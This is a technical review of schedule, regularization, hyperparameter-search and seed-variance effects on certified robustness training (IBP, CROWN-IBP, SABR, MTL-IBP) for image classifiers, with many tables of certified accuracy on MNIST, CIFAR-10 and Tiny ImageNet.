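The longer schedule raised certified accuracy in every row. It also raised natural accuracy by 4.9 points for both the fully normalised plain IBP network and the full recipe. With two other architectures, Wide-ResNet and ResNeXt, it raised certified accuracy by 1.2 to 3.7 points.

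Shi and colleagues' recipe gained the most from extra epochs, although they designed their changes to make short schedules work. It led fully normalised plain IBP by 1.07 points at 70 epochs and by 1.43 points at 160.

A component can raise certified accuracy on one schedule and lower it on another. Adding batch normalisation only after the convolutions lowered certified accuracy by 0.94 points at 70 epochs but raised it by 0.22 at 160. Adding the new initialisation to the fully normalised network raised accuracy by 0.28 points at 70 epochs but lowered it by 0.62 at 160. Some of these differences are small enough to be noise.

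The experiment can't show which part of the schedule caused the gain, because every part got longer. The ramp grew from 20 to 80 epochs, the time at full radius before the first learning-rate decay from 29 to 39, and the time after that decay from 20 to 40. The ramp changed most, so it is a plausible main cause, but checking this would require a run with an 80-epoch ramp and the original 49 epochs at full radius.

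### Ramp length with the total held fixed

Shi and colleagues came closer to isolating the ramp's effect on Tiny ImageNet at radius 1/255. All runs lasted 80 epochs and lowered the learning rate at epochs 60 and 70. The ramp took 10 or 20 of these epochs, which left 69 or 59 epochs, respectively, at the full radius.

| Network | Method | 10-epoch ramp | 20-epoch ramp |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN7 | Plain IBP | 17.08% | 17.16% |
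| CNN7 | CROWN-IBP | 17.19% | 16.65% |
| CNN7 | Shi and colleagues | 17.55% | 17.64% |
| Wide-ResNet | Plain IBP | 17.00% | 16.83% |
| Wide-ResNet | CROWN-IBP | 16.35% | 16.92% |
| Wide-ResNet | Shi and colleagues | 17.51% | 17.25% |
| ResNeXt | Plain IBP | 12.85% | 12.90% |
| ResNeXt | CROWN-IBP | 10.89% | 13.57% |
| ResNeXt | Shi and colleagues | 14.23% | 14.22% |

For plain IBP and the recipe of Shi and colleagues, doubling the ramp changed certified accuracy by at most 0.26 points in either direction, while natural accuracy rose by 0.2 to 1.3 points in all six comparisons. The changes for CROWN-IBP were larger and less consistent, ranging from −0.54 to +2.68 points. These are single runs, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little.

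Once a ramp is long enough for training to succeed, its length may matter little for IBP, at least at this radius. But 1/255 is an easy case, because the input intervals are eight times narrower than at 8/255 and a ramp of the same length increases the radius less per step. The effect could still be larger on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where going from 70 to 160 epochs brought a three-point gain. The next section describes an automated analysis by Kaulen and colleagues that examines ramp and warm-up length together with many other settings.

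### Do thousands of epochs help?

None of these experiments trains the same IBP network for both 160 and 3,200 epochs. The closest comparison is between the long IBP runs of Zhang and colleagues and the plain IBP runs of Shi and colleagues. The two networks have layers of the same widths, and both are certified with interval bounds. For the long runs, the table gives the best of the three κ settings.

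| Setting | Zhang and colleagues | Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 97.25% | 97.83% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 91.53% | 92.39% |
| MNIST, 0.4 | 85.20% | 87.97% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 44.81% | 51.25% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 29.19% | 32.99% |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 21.88% | 23.64% |

The runs with fewer epochs did better at every radius. Batch normalisation accounts for part of this, but at 8/255 Shi and colleagues reached 30.57% in 160 epochs without it, and 29.82% in 70, both above the 29.19% from 3,200 epochs. Extra epochs were therefore not needed to reach the accuracy of the early IBP papers. The comparison does not show that they do harm, because batch size, ramp shape and initialisation also differ between the papers.

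A similar comparison is possible for CROWN-IBP. Zhang and colleagues obtained 33.06% at 8/255 after 3,200 epochs. Without loss fusion, Shi and colleagues reached 31.98% in 160 epochs without batch normalisation and 33.07% with it. Comparing 33.06% with 31.98% suggests that twenty times as many epochs add about one point, but this is a rough estimate because the two results also differ in batch size and several other settings.

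More recent schedules have lengthened again, but only slightly. In *CTBENCH*, plain IBP with a 240-epoch schedule reached 35.28% certified accuracy at 8/255, while Shi and colleagues averaged 34.42% with 160 epochs. *CTBENCH* also tuned other settings, including the L1 penalty, and used a complete verifier, so the extra 80 epochs may explain only part of the 0.86-point difference, or none of it.

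### Learning-rate decay and time at the full radius

Zhang and colleagues found that lowering the learning rate later in the 3,200-epoch schedule improved both IBP and CROWN-IBP by around one point on CIFAR-10. For IBP at 8/255, with κ falling from 1 to 0.5, certified accuracy rose from 26.48% to 27.32%. They had also reduced the batch size to fit their hardware's memory, which increased the number of steps per epoch, so the gain may come from the later decay, the additional steps, or both.

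In every schedule with known decay points, the learning rate stays constant until the ramp ends, probably because the weights must keep adapting while the target changes. None of these papers tests lowering the rate during the ramp or changing only the decay points.

The effect of the target phase's length is just as uncertain. In the Tiny ImageNet runs, the target phase shrank by ten epochs as the ramp grew by ten, so a benefit from the longer ramp could have hidden a loss from the shorter target phase. In the CIFAR-10 runs, both phases grew together. A test that isolates the effect of the target phase's length would fix the ramp and the number of epochs after the first decay, and vary only the epochs in between.

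### The shape of the ramp

Shi and colleagues say that the slow start of their smoothed ramp stabilises training. None of the experiments described here compares the smoothed ramp with a linear ramp of equal length, so the size of any benefit is unknown.

The shape also changes other parts of their recipe. The weight of the two regularizers is

λ = λ₀ · (1 − ε/E)

where λ₀ is the starting weight, ε the current radius and E the target radius. On the illustrative smoothed curve in the first section, the regularizers therefore keep at least 90% of their weight for about 22 of 80 epochs, compared with 8 on a linear ramp.

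In Shi and colleagues' experiments, CROWN-IBP also weights the tighter bounds by 1 − ε/E. In the original version by Zhang and colleagues, this weight falls linearly with the epochs. Replacing a linear ramp with a smoothed one in Shi and colleagues' code would therefore prolong both the regularisation and the use of the tighter bounds. Testing the ramp's shape alone would require keeping both weights on their original schedules.

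### Training at a larger radius than the test

A certificate at one radius also holds at every smaller radius, because the smaller box lies inside the larger one. Training at a radius above the test radius therefore leaves some margin for error on unseen images. One CROWN-IBP network that Zhang and colleagues trained on MNIST at radius 0.4 reached 87.41% certified accuracy at 0.4, 92.98% at 0.3 and 95.87% at 0.2.

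Gowal and colleagues tested most directly how the training radius affects results at each test radius. They trained three network sizes on MNIST at radii of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, evaluated each network at radii up to 0.45, and plotted the best training radius for each test radius. Their results table uses a network trained at 0.2 for the test at 0.1, and one trained at 0.4 for the tests at 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. They conclude that training at a larger radius generalises better. They do not report the gain in points in the main text, and choosing the radius by test results makes any gain look somewhat larger than it is.

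The slack between training and test perturbations lowers natural accuracy. In Zhang and colleagues' IBP runs where κ fell from 1 to 0.5, the MNIST network trained at 0.2 reached 98.92% natural accuracy, and the one trained at 0.4 reached 97.88%. Shi and colleagues also train at 0.4 for tests at 0.3, citing overfitting as the reason.

On CIFAR-10, the training radius is usually only 10% larger than the test radius. Gowal and colleagues describe training and testing at the same radius, but Zhang and colleagues report that Gowal and colleagues' training radius was 1.1 times the test radius, and they use the same ratio. Shi and colleagues stopped using the larger radius because they found it made little difference, and they note that Lee and colleagues had found the same. They give no figures, so the effect could still be a few tenths of a percentage point.

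The toy network in the first section, whose lower bound on the margin is 0.3 − 4ε, illustrates why the two cases may differ. Raising the training radius by 10%, from 0.1 to 0.11, hardly changes the training objective. The bound-based loss increases from 0.744 to 0.766, whereas doubling the radius to 0.2 increases it to 0.974.

### What happens when papers quote each other's numbers

Suppose someone wants to know how much the recipe of Shi and colleagues improves on IBP for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The best IBP result of Zhang and colleagues is 29.19%, and the new recipe averages 34.42%, an apparent gain of 5.23 points. The intermediate runs make it possible to break this gain down:

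| Run | Certified accuracy | Difference from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Plain IBP, 3,200 epochs, Zhang and colleagues | 29.19% | |
| Plain IBP, 160 epochs, no batch normalisation | 30.57% | 1.38 |
| The same with normalisation after every layer | 32.99% | 2.42 |
| Full recipe of Shi and colleagues, 160 epochs | 34.42% | 1.43 |

The initialisation and regularizers account for 1.43 points, about a quarter of the apparent gain. Batch normalisation contributes 2.42 points, and the remaining 1.38 come from differences in the schedule, batch size and other training details. Comparing against the old IBP result would credit the whole gain to the new method. Shi and colleagues avoid this error by rerunning plain IBP on their own schedule with the same normalisation.

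The older number can also reflect a much larger difference in training. Zhang and colleagues learned from Gowal and colleagues that the latter's 32.04% at 8/255 required an additional loss on attacked images. Without that loss, certified accuracy was 27.09% with the same kind of verifier, so quoting 32.04% as the result of IBP alone overstates the baseline by about five points.

Rerunning every method on one schedule removes these mismatches, but the common schedule may favour one of the methods. Xu and colleagues reported 33.38% certified accuracy for CROWN-IBP with loss fusion after 2,000 epochs. Shi and colleagues reran it for 160 epochs and got 30.33%, even with extra batch normalisation. Shi and colleagues' own recipe beats the published result by 1.04 points and the rerun by 4.09. They acknowledge that this version of CROWN-IBP usually needs more epochs.

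They saw a similar loss with a network whose neurons compute L-infinity distances, an architecture from a separate line of work. Its published certified accuracy was 35.10% after 800 epochs. When they shortened the whole schedule proportionally to 160 epochs, accuracy fell to 31.56%.

Zhang and colleagues replaced the 100-epoch recipe for MNIST at 0.4 with their own 200-epoch one, which also has a larger batch size and a lower learning rate. CROWN-IBP improved from 87.16% to 87.94%, while IBP became worse by about one to two points. IBP had reached 85.20% on the original schedule with κ falling from 1 to 0. CROWN-IBP therefore leads by 2.0 points if both methods use the old schedule, by roughly 3.7 to 4.7 if both use the new one, and by 2.7 if each uses the schedule that suits it better.

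## How much does the strength of regularization change certified accuracy?

For plain IBP, a light L1 penalty on the weights changes certified accuracy by less than a point in all five usual settings. The regularizer that Shi and colleagues apply during the ramp adds about two points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with a 160-epoch schedule. Changing the share of clean loss in the training objective mainly trades natural accuracy against certified accuracy, and its separate effect is harder to measure. These settings interact, so testing only one of them can give misleading results.

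### What the L1 penalty does to the bounds

The L1 penalty adds a small multiple of the sum of the weights' absolute values to the loss. The same sum determines how fast the intervals widen in the formulas given earlier.

Batch normalisation complicates this link because it cancels any constant factor in the weights. Training must therefore reduce the interval's width relative to the spread of the neuron's values over the batch to narrow the normalised interval. For a neuron that gives equal weight to n independent inputs, the sum of absolute weights grows as n and the spread as √n, so their ratio is √n, compared with 1 for a neuron that uses a single input. An L1 penalty favours such sparse weights because it pushes small weights all the way to zero.

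The penalty is tiny at the start of training. Shi and colleagues' initialisation makes each neuron's absolute weights sum to 2 on average. CNN7 has about 1,000 filters and fully connected neurons in total, so a penalty weight of 10⁻⁶ adds about 0.002 to a loss that starts near 2.3 or higher. The penalty can still matter because it pushes the weights toward zero at every step.

Mao and colleagues use the penalty mainly against overfitting. They found that networks trained with published settings often overfitted strongly, and they searched for an L1 weight at which accuracy on training and held-out images roughly matched. They also trained plain IBP with several weights in each setting:

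| Setting | L1 weight | Natural accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 0 | 98.92% | 98.21% |
| | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 98.84% | 98.22% |
| | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 98.87% | 98.26% |
| | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 98.85% | 98.13% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 0 | 98.52% | 93.56% |
| | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 98.54% | 93.82% |
| | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 98.51% | 93.66% |
| | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 98.40% | 93.76% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 0 | 67.81% | 55.45% |
| | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 67.49% | 55.99% |
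| | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 66.15% | 55.01% |
| | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 65.41% | 54.11% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0 | 48.51% | 35.28% |
| | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 48.31% | 34.36% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 0 | 25.68% | 19.04% |
| | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 26.26% | 19.82% |
| | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 26.37% | 19.80% |
| | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 26.77% | 19.82% |

### Which of these steps exceed the noise

Each row is a single run. For plain IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the standard deviation over three seeds is 0.68 points, so the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.68, or 0.96 points. The changes between neighbouring L1 weights are +0.54, −0.98 and −0.90 points, which are too small to distinguish from noise.

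Certified accuracy falls by 1.88 points in total, from 55.99% to 54.11%, which is about twice the standard deviation of the difference between two runs. But this is the largest gap among four runs, and four runs that differed only in their seed would span 1.4 points on average. Natural accuracy also falls at every step, by 2.4 points in all, which makes a real loss at the higher weights more likely. The evidence for a gain at 10⁻⁶ is weaker, because plain IBP with the chosen penalty averaged 55.32% over three seeds, slightly below the single run without any penalty.

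The next table applies the same comparison to all five settings. The last column divides the change by √2 times the seed standard deviation.

| Setting | L1 weights compared | Change in points | Seed standard deviation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 0 and 2 × 10⁻⁶ | +0.05 | 0.03 | 1.2 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 0 and 1 × 10⁻⁶ | +0.26 | 0.10 | 1.8 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 0 and 1 × 10⁻⁶ | +0.54 | 0.68 | 0.6 |
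| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0 and 1 × 10⁻⁶ | −0.92 | 0.28 | 2.3 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 0 and 1 × 10⁻⁵ | +0.78 | 0.19 | 2.9 |

The gain on Tiny ImageNet is the best supported, because all three runs with a penalty are within 0.02 points of each other and well above the run without one. The loss on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is probably real too, although it is based on only two runs. Three seeds give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, so the ratios are also rough.

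### The regularizer used during the ramp

This regularizer keeps the intervals from widening and inactive neurons from dominating a layer. Shi and colleagues tested its two terms separately on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with their initialisation and full batch normalisation. The table gives certified accuracy as the mean and standard deviation of five runs.

| Terms in use | 70 epochs | 160 epochs |
|---|---|---|
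| Neither | 30.40% ± 0.35 | 32.37% ± 0.34 |
| Tightness only | 31.04% ± 0.49 | 33.26% ± 0.20 |
| Balance only | 30.62% ± 0.23 | 33.54% ± 0.44 |
| Both | 31.19% ± 0.24 | 34.42% ± 0.32 |

Together, the two terms add 0.79 points on the short schedule and 2.05 on the long one. These gains are about four and ten times the standard error of the difference, so they are very unlikely to be noise. On the long schedule, the terms add 0.89 and 1.17 points when used separately, which sum to almost exactly the joint gain.

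The experiment compares training with and without the regularizer, so it doesn't show how strong the regularizer should be. Mao and colleagues set its starting weight to 0.5 on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and to 0.2 on Tiny ImageNet, without an ablation. Because this weight shrinks only as the radius grows, a longer ramp also increases total regularization.

### The share of clean loss

Mixing clean loss into the objective relaxes the pressure on the bounds. Write m for the margin on the unperturbed input and r for the distance from m down to its IBP lower bound. With two classes, the mixed loss is

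L = κ · log(1 + exp(−m)) + (1 − κ) · log(1 + exp(r − m)).

In the toy network of the first section, at radius 0.1, m is 0.3 and r is 0.4. With κ = 0, the loss falls at a rate of 0.525 both as r shrinks and as m grows. With κ = 0.5, the rate is 0.262 for r and 0.475 for m. An equal mixture therefore halves the gain from narrowing the intervals but reduces the gain from enlarging the clean margin by only a tenth. The optimiser can then keep weights that help classification even if they widen the bounds.

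Mao and colleagues express the same choice as a robust weight, which equals 1 − κ. They tried 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 and report that values below 1 can improve both natural and certified accuracy by a large margin when the radius is small. They give no figures, but the weights they selected fit the claim. On MNIST at 0.1, they chose 0.7 for SABR, TAPS, STAPS and MTL-IBP. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, they chose 0.7 for SABR and 0.9 for MTL-IBP. On Tiny ImageNet, they chose 0.7 for MTL-IBP. All six methods use 1.0 at the two larger radii, and plain IBP and CROWN-IBP use it in every setting.

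Some earlier code could not train with such a mixture because it computed the clean and robust losses with different batch-normalisation statistics. Mao and colleagues had to correct this first. Part of the benefit they describe may therefore have been unavailable to the original versions of these methods.

An older experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of κ, though only at a large radius. Zhang and colleagues ran IBP on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 for 3,200 epochs. Certified accuracy was 1.87 points lower when κ ended at 0.5 than when it ended at 0, the best setting.

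### Propagation tightness

The training loss itself constrains the weights, and Mao and colleagues measure this constraint with propagation tightness. They replace the ReLU network near an input with a linear one, then divide the half-width of the best possible output bound by the half-width of the IBP bound. A value of 1 means IBP is exact, and a value near 0 means its bounds are very loose.

In the toy network, the IBP bound on the margin falls twice as fast with the radius as the true minimum, so the tightness is 0.5. For two linear layers with weights W₁ and W₂, the two half-widths are

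best possible: |W₂W₁| · ε
IBP: |W₂| |W₁| · ε

with the entries of each row summed. They are equal only if all the paths from an input to an output push that output in the same direction. In the toy network, x₁ raises the margin through one hidden neuron and lowers it through the other. The two effects cancel in reality, but IBP adds them. A network with high tightness has to give up most such cancellations, which restricts the functions it can represent.

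At the small radii, MNIST at 0.1 and CIFAR-10 at 2/255, Mao and colleagues found a perfectly negative correlation between tightness and certified accuracy across the six methods. The best networks had a tightness close to zero. A related pattern appears in the share of CIFAR-10 test images that different verifiers certify at 2/255:

| Training method | IBP bounds | CROWN-IBP bounds | Complete verifier |
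|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 54.22% | 54.57% | 55.99% |
| CROWN-IBP | 49.92% | 54.86% | 57.11% |
| TAPS | 28.22% | 50.14% | 61.27% |
| SABR | 12.12% | 44.79% | 63.61% |
| STAPS | 0.72% | 30.92% | 64.21% |
| MTL-IBP | 0.62% | 23.31% | 64.41% |

The ranking by IBP bounds is the exact reverse of the ranking by the complete verifier. Less regularization therefore improves certified accuracy at this radius only if a strong verifier does the final check.

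At MNIST 0.3 and CIFAR-10 8/255, the relationship was unclear. Networks with similar tightness could differ considerably in certified accuracy, and the best network was not always the least regularized one. Tightness was also much higher overall. This makes sense because slack in the bounds hurts certification more at a larger radius. In the toy network, the gap between the IBP bound and the true minimum is 2ε, which is small next to a margin of 0.3 when ε is 0.01 but large when ε is 0.1.

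These correlations compare only six networks per setting, and the training methods differ in more than their tightness. A more direct test varied the main trade-off parameter within SABR, STAPS and MTL-IBP at 2/255. Reducing regularization at first improved both natural and certified accuracy, but beyond some point certified accuracy dropped sharply while natural accuracy kept rising. Certified accuracy was therefore highest with some regularization, even at this small radius.

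This may also explain part of the L1 results. At 8/255, the bound-based loss already constrains the weights heavily, and a further penalty appears to do harm. The small gain on MNIST at 0.3 does not fit this explanation, but it is within the noise.

### A search over all the settings together

Kaulen and colleagues varied these settings jointly for IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP. For each method and setting, they ran three searches with different seeds, training 100 networks in each. They chose the first ten configurations in a search at random and each later one using a statistical model fitted to the results so far.

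Each search looked for a Pareto front between natural and certified accuracy. A configuration is on the front if no other configuration found beats it on one measure while at least matching it on the other. Complete verification of every network would have taken too much computation, so the searches used test-set certified accuracy from fast, incomplete verifiers. Only a selection from each front went through complete verification.

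The search space had 12 to 14 settings, depending on the method. The main ranges were:

| Setting | Range |
|---|---|
| Warm-up | 0 to 5 epochs |
| Ramp | 10 epochs to 75% of training |
| Learning rate | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻¹ |
| Learning-rate decay factor | 10⁻⁵ to 0.9 |
| L1 weight | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁴ |
| Weight of the ramp regularizer | 0 to 1 |
| Training radius relative to test radius | 1 to 2 |
| Optimiser | Adam, AdamW or RAdam |
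| κ at start and end (IBP, CROWN-IBP) | 0 to 1, never rising |
| Final share of CROWN-IBP bounds (CROWN-IBP) | 0 to 1 |
| Relative size of the small box (SABR) | 0.001 to 0.5 |
| α, the weight of the IBP loss (MTL-IBP) | 0.001 to 0.5 |
| Attack steps (SABR, MTL-IBP) | 1 to 10 |
| Attack radius factor (SABR, MTL-IBP) | 1 to 3 |

The total number of epochs was fixed at 160 for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and for Tiny ImageNet, and at 260 for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, so a longer ramp always meant a shorter target phase. Some search ranges may also have been too narrow. For SABR at 8/255, Mao and colleagues used a relative box size of 0.7, above the search's upper limit of 0.5, and one of the best SABR configurations found is exactly at that limit.

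### What an importance score measures

To find out which settings mattered, Kaulen and colleagues applied functional analysis of variance (fANOVA). This technique fits a model that predicts accuracy from the settings. For each setting, it averages the predictions over all values of the other settings and measures how much this average changes across the range. The importance score is

variance of the averaged prediction as one setting changes / variance of all predictions.

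Four of the 160-epoch averages from Shi and colleagues show how the score works and where it can mislead:

| | No regularizer | Both terms |
|---|---|---|
| Default initialisation | 32.99% | 33.66% |
| New initialisation | 32.37% | 34.42% |

If we treat these four averages as the predictions, the regularizer gets a score of 79% and the initialisation gets 0.2%. The remaining 20% belongs to their interaction, the variation that neither explains alone. The initialisation scores near zero because it helps when the regularizer is used and hurts when it isn't, and the two effects nearly cancel in the average. Removing it from the full recipe still makes the result 0.76 points worse.

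Testing one change at a time from the default would be just as misleading. The initialisation alone loses 0.62 points and the regularizer alone gains 0.67, so the two together would gain 0.05 if their effects simply added. The measured joint gain is 1.43 points. The difference of 1.38 is more than four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be noise.

### Which settings mattered

For plain IBP, the starting and final values of κ scored highly in every setting. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that IBP does better with more weight on the clean loss than recent recipes use. The table shows the two ends and the middle of each front on CIFAR-10. Some published values for the final κ exceed the starting κ, which the search did not allow, so they are probably multipliers of the starting value, and the table treats them that way.

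| Test radius | Natural accuracy | Certified accuracy | Final κ | Training radius / test radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 75.26% | 54.29% | 0.89 | 1.25 |
| 2/255 | 71.40% | 55.54% | 0.51 | 1.03 |
| 2/255 | 69.18% | 55.99% | 0.18 | 1.00 |
| 8/255 | 62.20% | 28.33% | 0.72 | 1.01 |
| 8/255 | 56.87% | 32.83% | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 8/255 | 50.98% | 35.35% | 0.46 | 1.47 |

With κ = 0, Mao and colleagues obtained 67.49% natural and 55.99% certified accuracy at 2/255. The last configuration for that radius matches this certified accuracy, with natural accuracy 1.7 points higher. Raising κ at 2/255 increased natural accuracy a lot and reduced certified accuracy only a little, but at 8/255 much more certified accuracy was lost for each point of natural accuracy gained.

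The last two rows suggest that κ also interacts with the training radius. Their final κ is similar, but the network trained at 1.47 times the test radius has 2.5 points more certified accuracy. A larger training radius can apparently make up for a high share of clean loss, which varying only κ at the standard radius would not reveal. The two configurations also differ in ramp length and other settings, so the training radius may not explain the whole difference.

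κ was important for CROWN-IBP as well. The final share of the tighter CROWN-IBP bounds was another main influence on certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. The listed configurations keep this share between 0.87 and 1 at 2/255 and below 0.06 at 8/255. This agrees with the older results cited by Lee and colleagues, in which the shift to interval bounds helped at 8/255 and hurt at 2/255.

At 2/255, the best CROWN-IBP configuration reached 76.33% natural and 60.94% certified accuracy, compared with 67.60% and 57.11% in the benchmark of Mao and colleagues. But Kaulen and colleagues also switched off loss fusion on CIFAR-10, so the gain can't be attributed to κ alone.

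For SABR and MTL-IBP, the most influential settings included the relative box size and α, which control how much IBP loss the training uses. The attack settings and the training radius often mattered too.

The two other forms of regularization showed weaker patterns. On Tiny ImageNet, CROWN-IBP gave better trade-offs when the ramp regularizer had a lower weight than in earlier work. Elsewhere, good configurations used ramp weights from 0 to 0.9. The L1 weights broadly support the ablation by Mao and colleagues. At 8/255, every listed configuration has an L1 weight below 7 × 10⁻⁷, and most for Tiny ImageNet are between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵.

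### Ramp and warm-up in the search

Kaulen and colleagues link several improvements to the schedule. SABR did better with longer ramps on CIFAR-10 but with shorter ones on Tiny ImageNet, and MTL-IBP benefited from more warm-up epochs on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. For plain IBP, they report that high κ worked together with longer ramps and warm-ups. The table compares the schedules, in epochs, from their listed configurations with those of Mao and colleagues.

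| Method and setting | Warm-up, Mao and colleagues | Warm-up, search | Ramp, Mao and colleagues | Ramp, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP, CIFAR-10 2/255 | 1 | 1–3 | 80 | 67–89 |
| IBP, CIFAR-10 8/255 | 1 | 2–4 | 120 | 129–163 |
| SABR, CIFAR-10 2/255 | 1 | 1–3 | 80 | 104–108 |
| SABR, Tiny ImageNet | 1 | 1–2 | 80 | 25–44 |
| MTL-IBP, CIFAR-10 2/255 | 1 | 4–5 | 80 | 74–83 |

The longer ramps do not contain more optimiser steps, because Kaulen and colleagues used batches of 512 images, while Mao and colleagues used 128. With the larger batches, a 105-epoch ramp on CIFAR-10 has about 10,000 steps, a third of the 31,000 in the usual 80-epoch ramp. The search may have selected more epochs partly because each epoch had fewer steps, so it is unclear whether SABR would also gain from a longer ramp at the usual batch size.

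The shorter ramps on Tiny ImageNet do not have this problem, since they are shorter by both measures. They fit the earlier finding that ramp length matters little at this radius once training succeeds, because a shorter ramp leaves more epochs at the full radius.

### What single-seed trials leave open

The searches trained each configuration once, so a lucky run could place a mediocre configuration on the front. When Kaulen and colleagues retrained the configurations from the CIFAR-10 fronts at 2/255 with three seeds each, some were worse than others on both measures. They treat differences of up to 0.5 points as insignificant, because that was the largest standard deviation they observed.

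Noise of this size probably doesn't undermine the high scores for κ, α or the SABR box size, which can change accuracy by many points across their ranges. It matters more when comparing configurations near the front that have similar accuracy. For MTL-IBP at 2/255, one listed configuration with a five-epoch warm-up has 64.54% certified accuracy and another has 64.61%, a difference that a change of seed can easily cause.

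The scores also depend on the search ranges. An L1 weight of 10⁻⁴ is 20 times the highest value in the IBP ablation on CIFAR-10, so a score computed over the full range is of little use for choosing between 0 and 10⁻⁶. Each score averages over good and bad configurations, so a setting that matters little on average may still matter near the best ones.

The fANOVA analysis used certified accuracy from the incomplete verifiers. At 8/255, their rankings of the configurations on the fronts closely matched the complete verifier's, with rank correlations between 0.84 and 1. For MTL-IBP at 2/255, the correlation was only 0.33 over ten configurations. The evidence for a longer MTL-IBP warm-up comes from this setting, so the longer warm-up needs to be tested directly with several seeds and complete verification.

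Kaulen and colleagues compared joint tuning with changing a single parameter. They trained a published MTL-IBP configuration with 20 values of α and used CROWN to compare the results with the fronts from their joint search. The joint search was competitive at 8/255 and found some better trade-offs at 2/255. It used 300 training runs instead of 20, although experts had already tuned the published configuration.

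## How much does certified accuracy vary between random seeds?

With the usual certified-training recipes, the standard deviation of certified accuracy across seeds is about 0.4 points on CIFAR-10, 0.3 on Tiny ImageNet and 0.1 on MNIST. Most of the evidence comes from sets of three or five runs, too few to tell which methods are more stable. Networks trained without a certified loss can vary by tens of points if the test radius is close to the limit of their robustness.

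### Six methods with three seeds each

Mao and colleagues trained all six certified methods in *CTBENCH* with three seeds in every setting. The table gives the mean certified accuracy in percent and its standard deviation across seeds in percentage points.

| Method | MNIST, 0.1 | MNIST, 0.3 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 98.25 ± 0.03 | 93.82 ± 0.10 | 55.32 ± 0.68 | 34.99 ± 0.28 | 19.87 ± 0.19 |
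| CROWN-IBP | 98.17 ± 0.05 | 93.84 ± 0.12 | 56.69 ± 0.58 | 32.49 ± 0.18 | 21.69 ± 0.42 |
| SABR | 98.42 ± 0.03 | 93.64 ± 0.06 | 63.62 ± 0.22 | 34.97 ± 0.62 | 21.14 ± 0.20 |
| TAPS | 98.50 ± 0.04 | 93.90 ± 0.11 | 61.37 ± 0.09 | 34.89 ± 0.40 | 21.54 ± 0.22 |
| STAPS | 98.38 ± 0.10 | 93.60 ± 0.05 | 63.96 ± 0.27 | 35.32 ± 0.25 | 22.03 ± 0.25 |
| MTL-IBP | 98.31 ± 0.06 | 93.82 ± 0.21 | 64.00 ± 0.37 | 35.23 ± 0.18 | 27.49 ± 0.21 |

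The deviations run from 0.03 to 0.21 points on MNIST, from 0.09 to 0.68 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.19 to 0.42 on Tiny ImageNet. Averaging the six variances in each setting and taking the square root gives one pooled figure per setting, which makes it easier to compare certified with natural accuracy:

| Setting | Certified accuracy | Natural accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
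| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 0.26 | 0.31 |

Certified and natural accuracy vary by similar amounts, except on MNIST at 0.3, where certified accuracy varies more than three times as much. The networks in that setting classify about 98.6% of the unperturbed images correctly, so few images can change from right to wrong between runs. They certify only about 94%, which probably leaves more borderline cases.

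The main results in *CTBENCH* come from one fixed seed and tend to be slightly high. In 23 of the 30 combinations of method and setting, the single-seed certified accuracy is above the three-seed mean. Averaged across the six methods, the excess is 0.27 points at 2/255 and 0.18 at 8/255. Natural accuracy is above its mean in only 18 combinations. Tuning is a likely cause, because searching for the best certified accuracy with one seed favours settings that happened to do well with that seed.

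The headline run is almost certainly one of the three runs. None of three numbers can be more than 1.155 sample standard deviations from their mean, and several headline figures come close to this limit while none exceeds it. The gap between the headline run and the average of the other two is therefore 1.5 times its gap to the three-run mean, or about 0.4 points at 2/255. For plain IBP at that radius, the headline figure is 55.99%, and the other two runs must average about 55.0%.

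Mao and colleagues report that earlier papers also used three seeds but published only the best result. If results are normally distributed, the best of three runs is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. With a standard deviation of 0.42 points across seeds, the published figure would be on average 0.36 points above the mean.

### How little three runs reveal

An estimate of the standard deviation from three runs is very imprecise. If s is the estimate from n runs and σ is the true value, then for normally distributed results

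(n − 1) · s² / σ²

follows a chi-square distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. For three runs this gives a simple formula:

P(s < kσ) = 1 − exp(−k²).

The estimated standard deviation is less than half the true value in 22% of cases and more than 1.5 times it in 11%. The next table gives the 95% interval for the true standard deviation, as multiples of the estimate.

| Runs | Lower end | Upper end |
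|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52 | 6.28 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 2.87 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 1.83 |
| 20 | 0.76 | 1.46 |

At 2/255, TAPS has the smallest measured standard deviation, 0.09 points, and plain IBP has the largest, 0.68. The two methods may well be equally stable, because the true value could be as high as 0.57 for TAPS and as low as 0.35 for plain IBP. If all six methods had a true standard deviation of 0.42 points, there would be about a 24% chance of measuring 0.09 or less for at least one of them, and about a 37% chance of measuring 0.68 or more for at least one.

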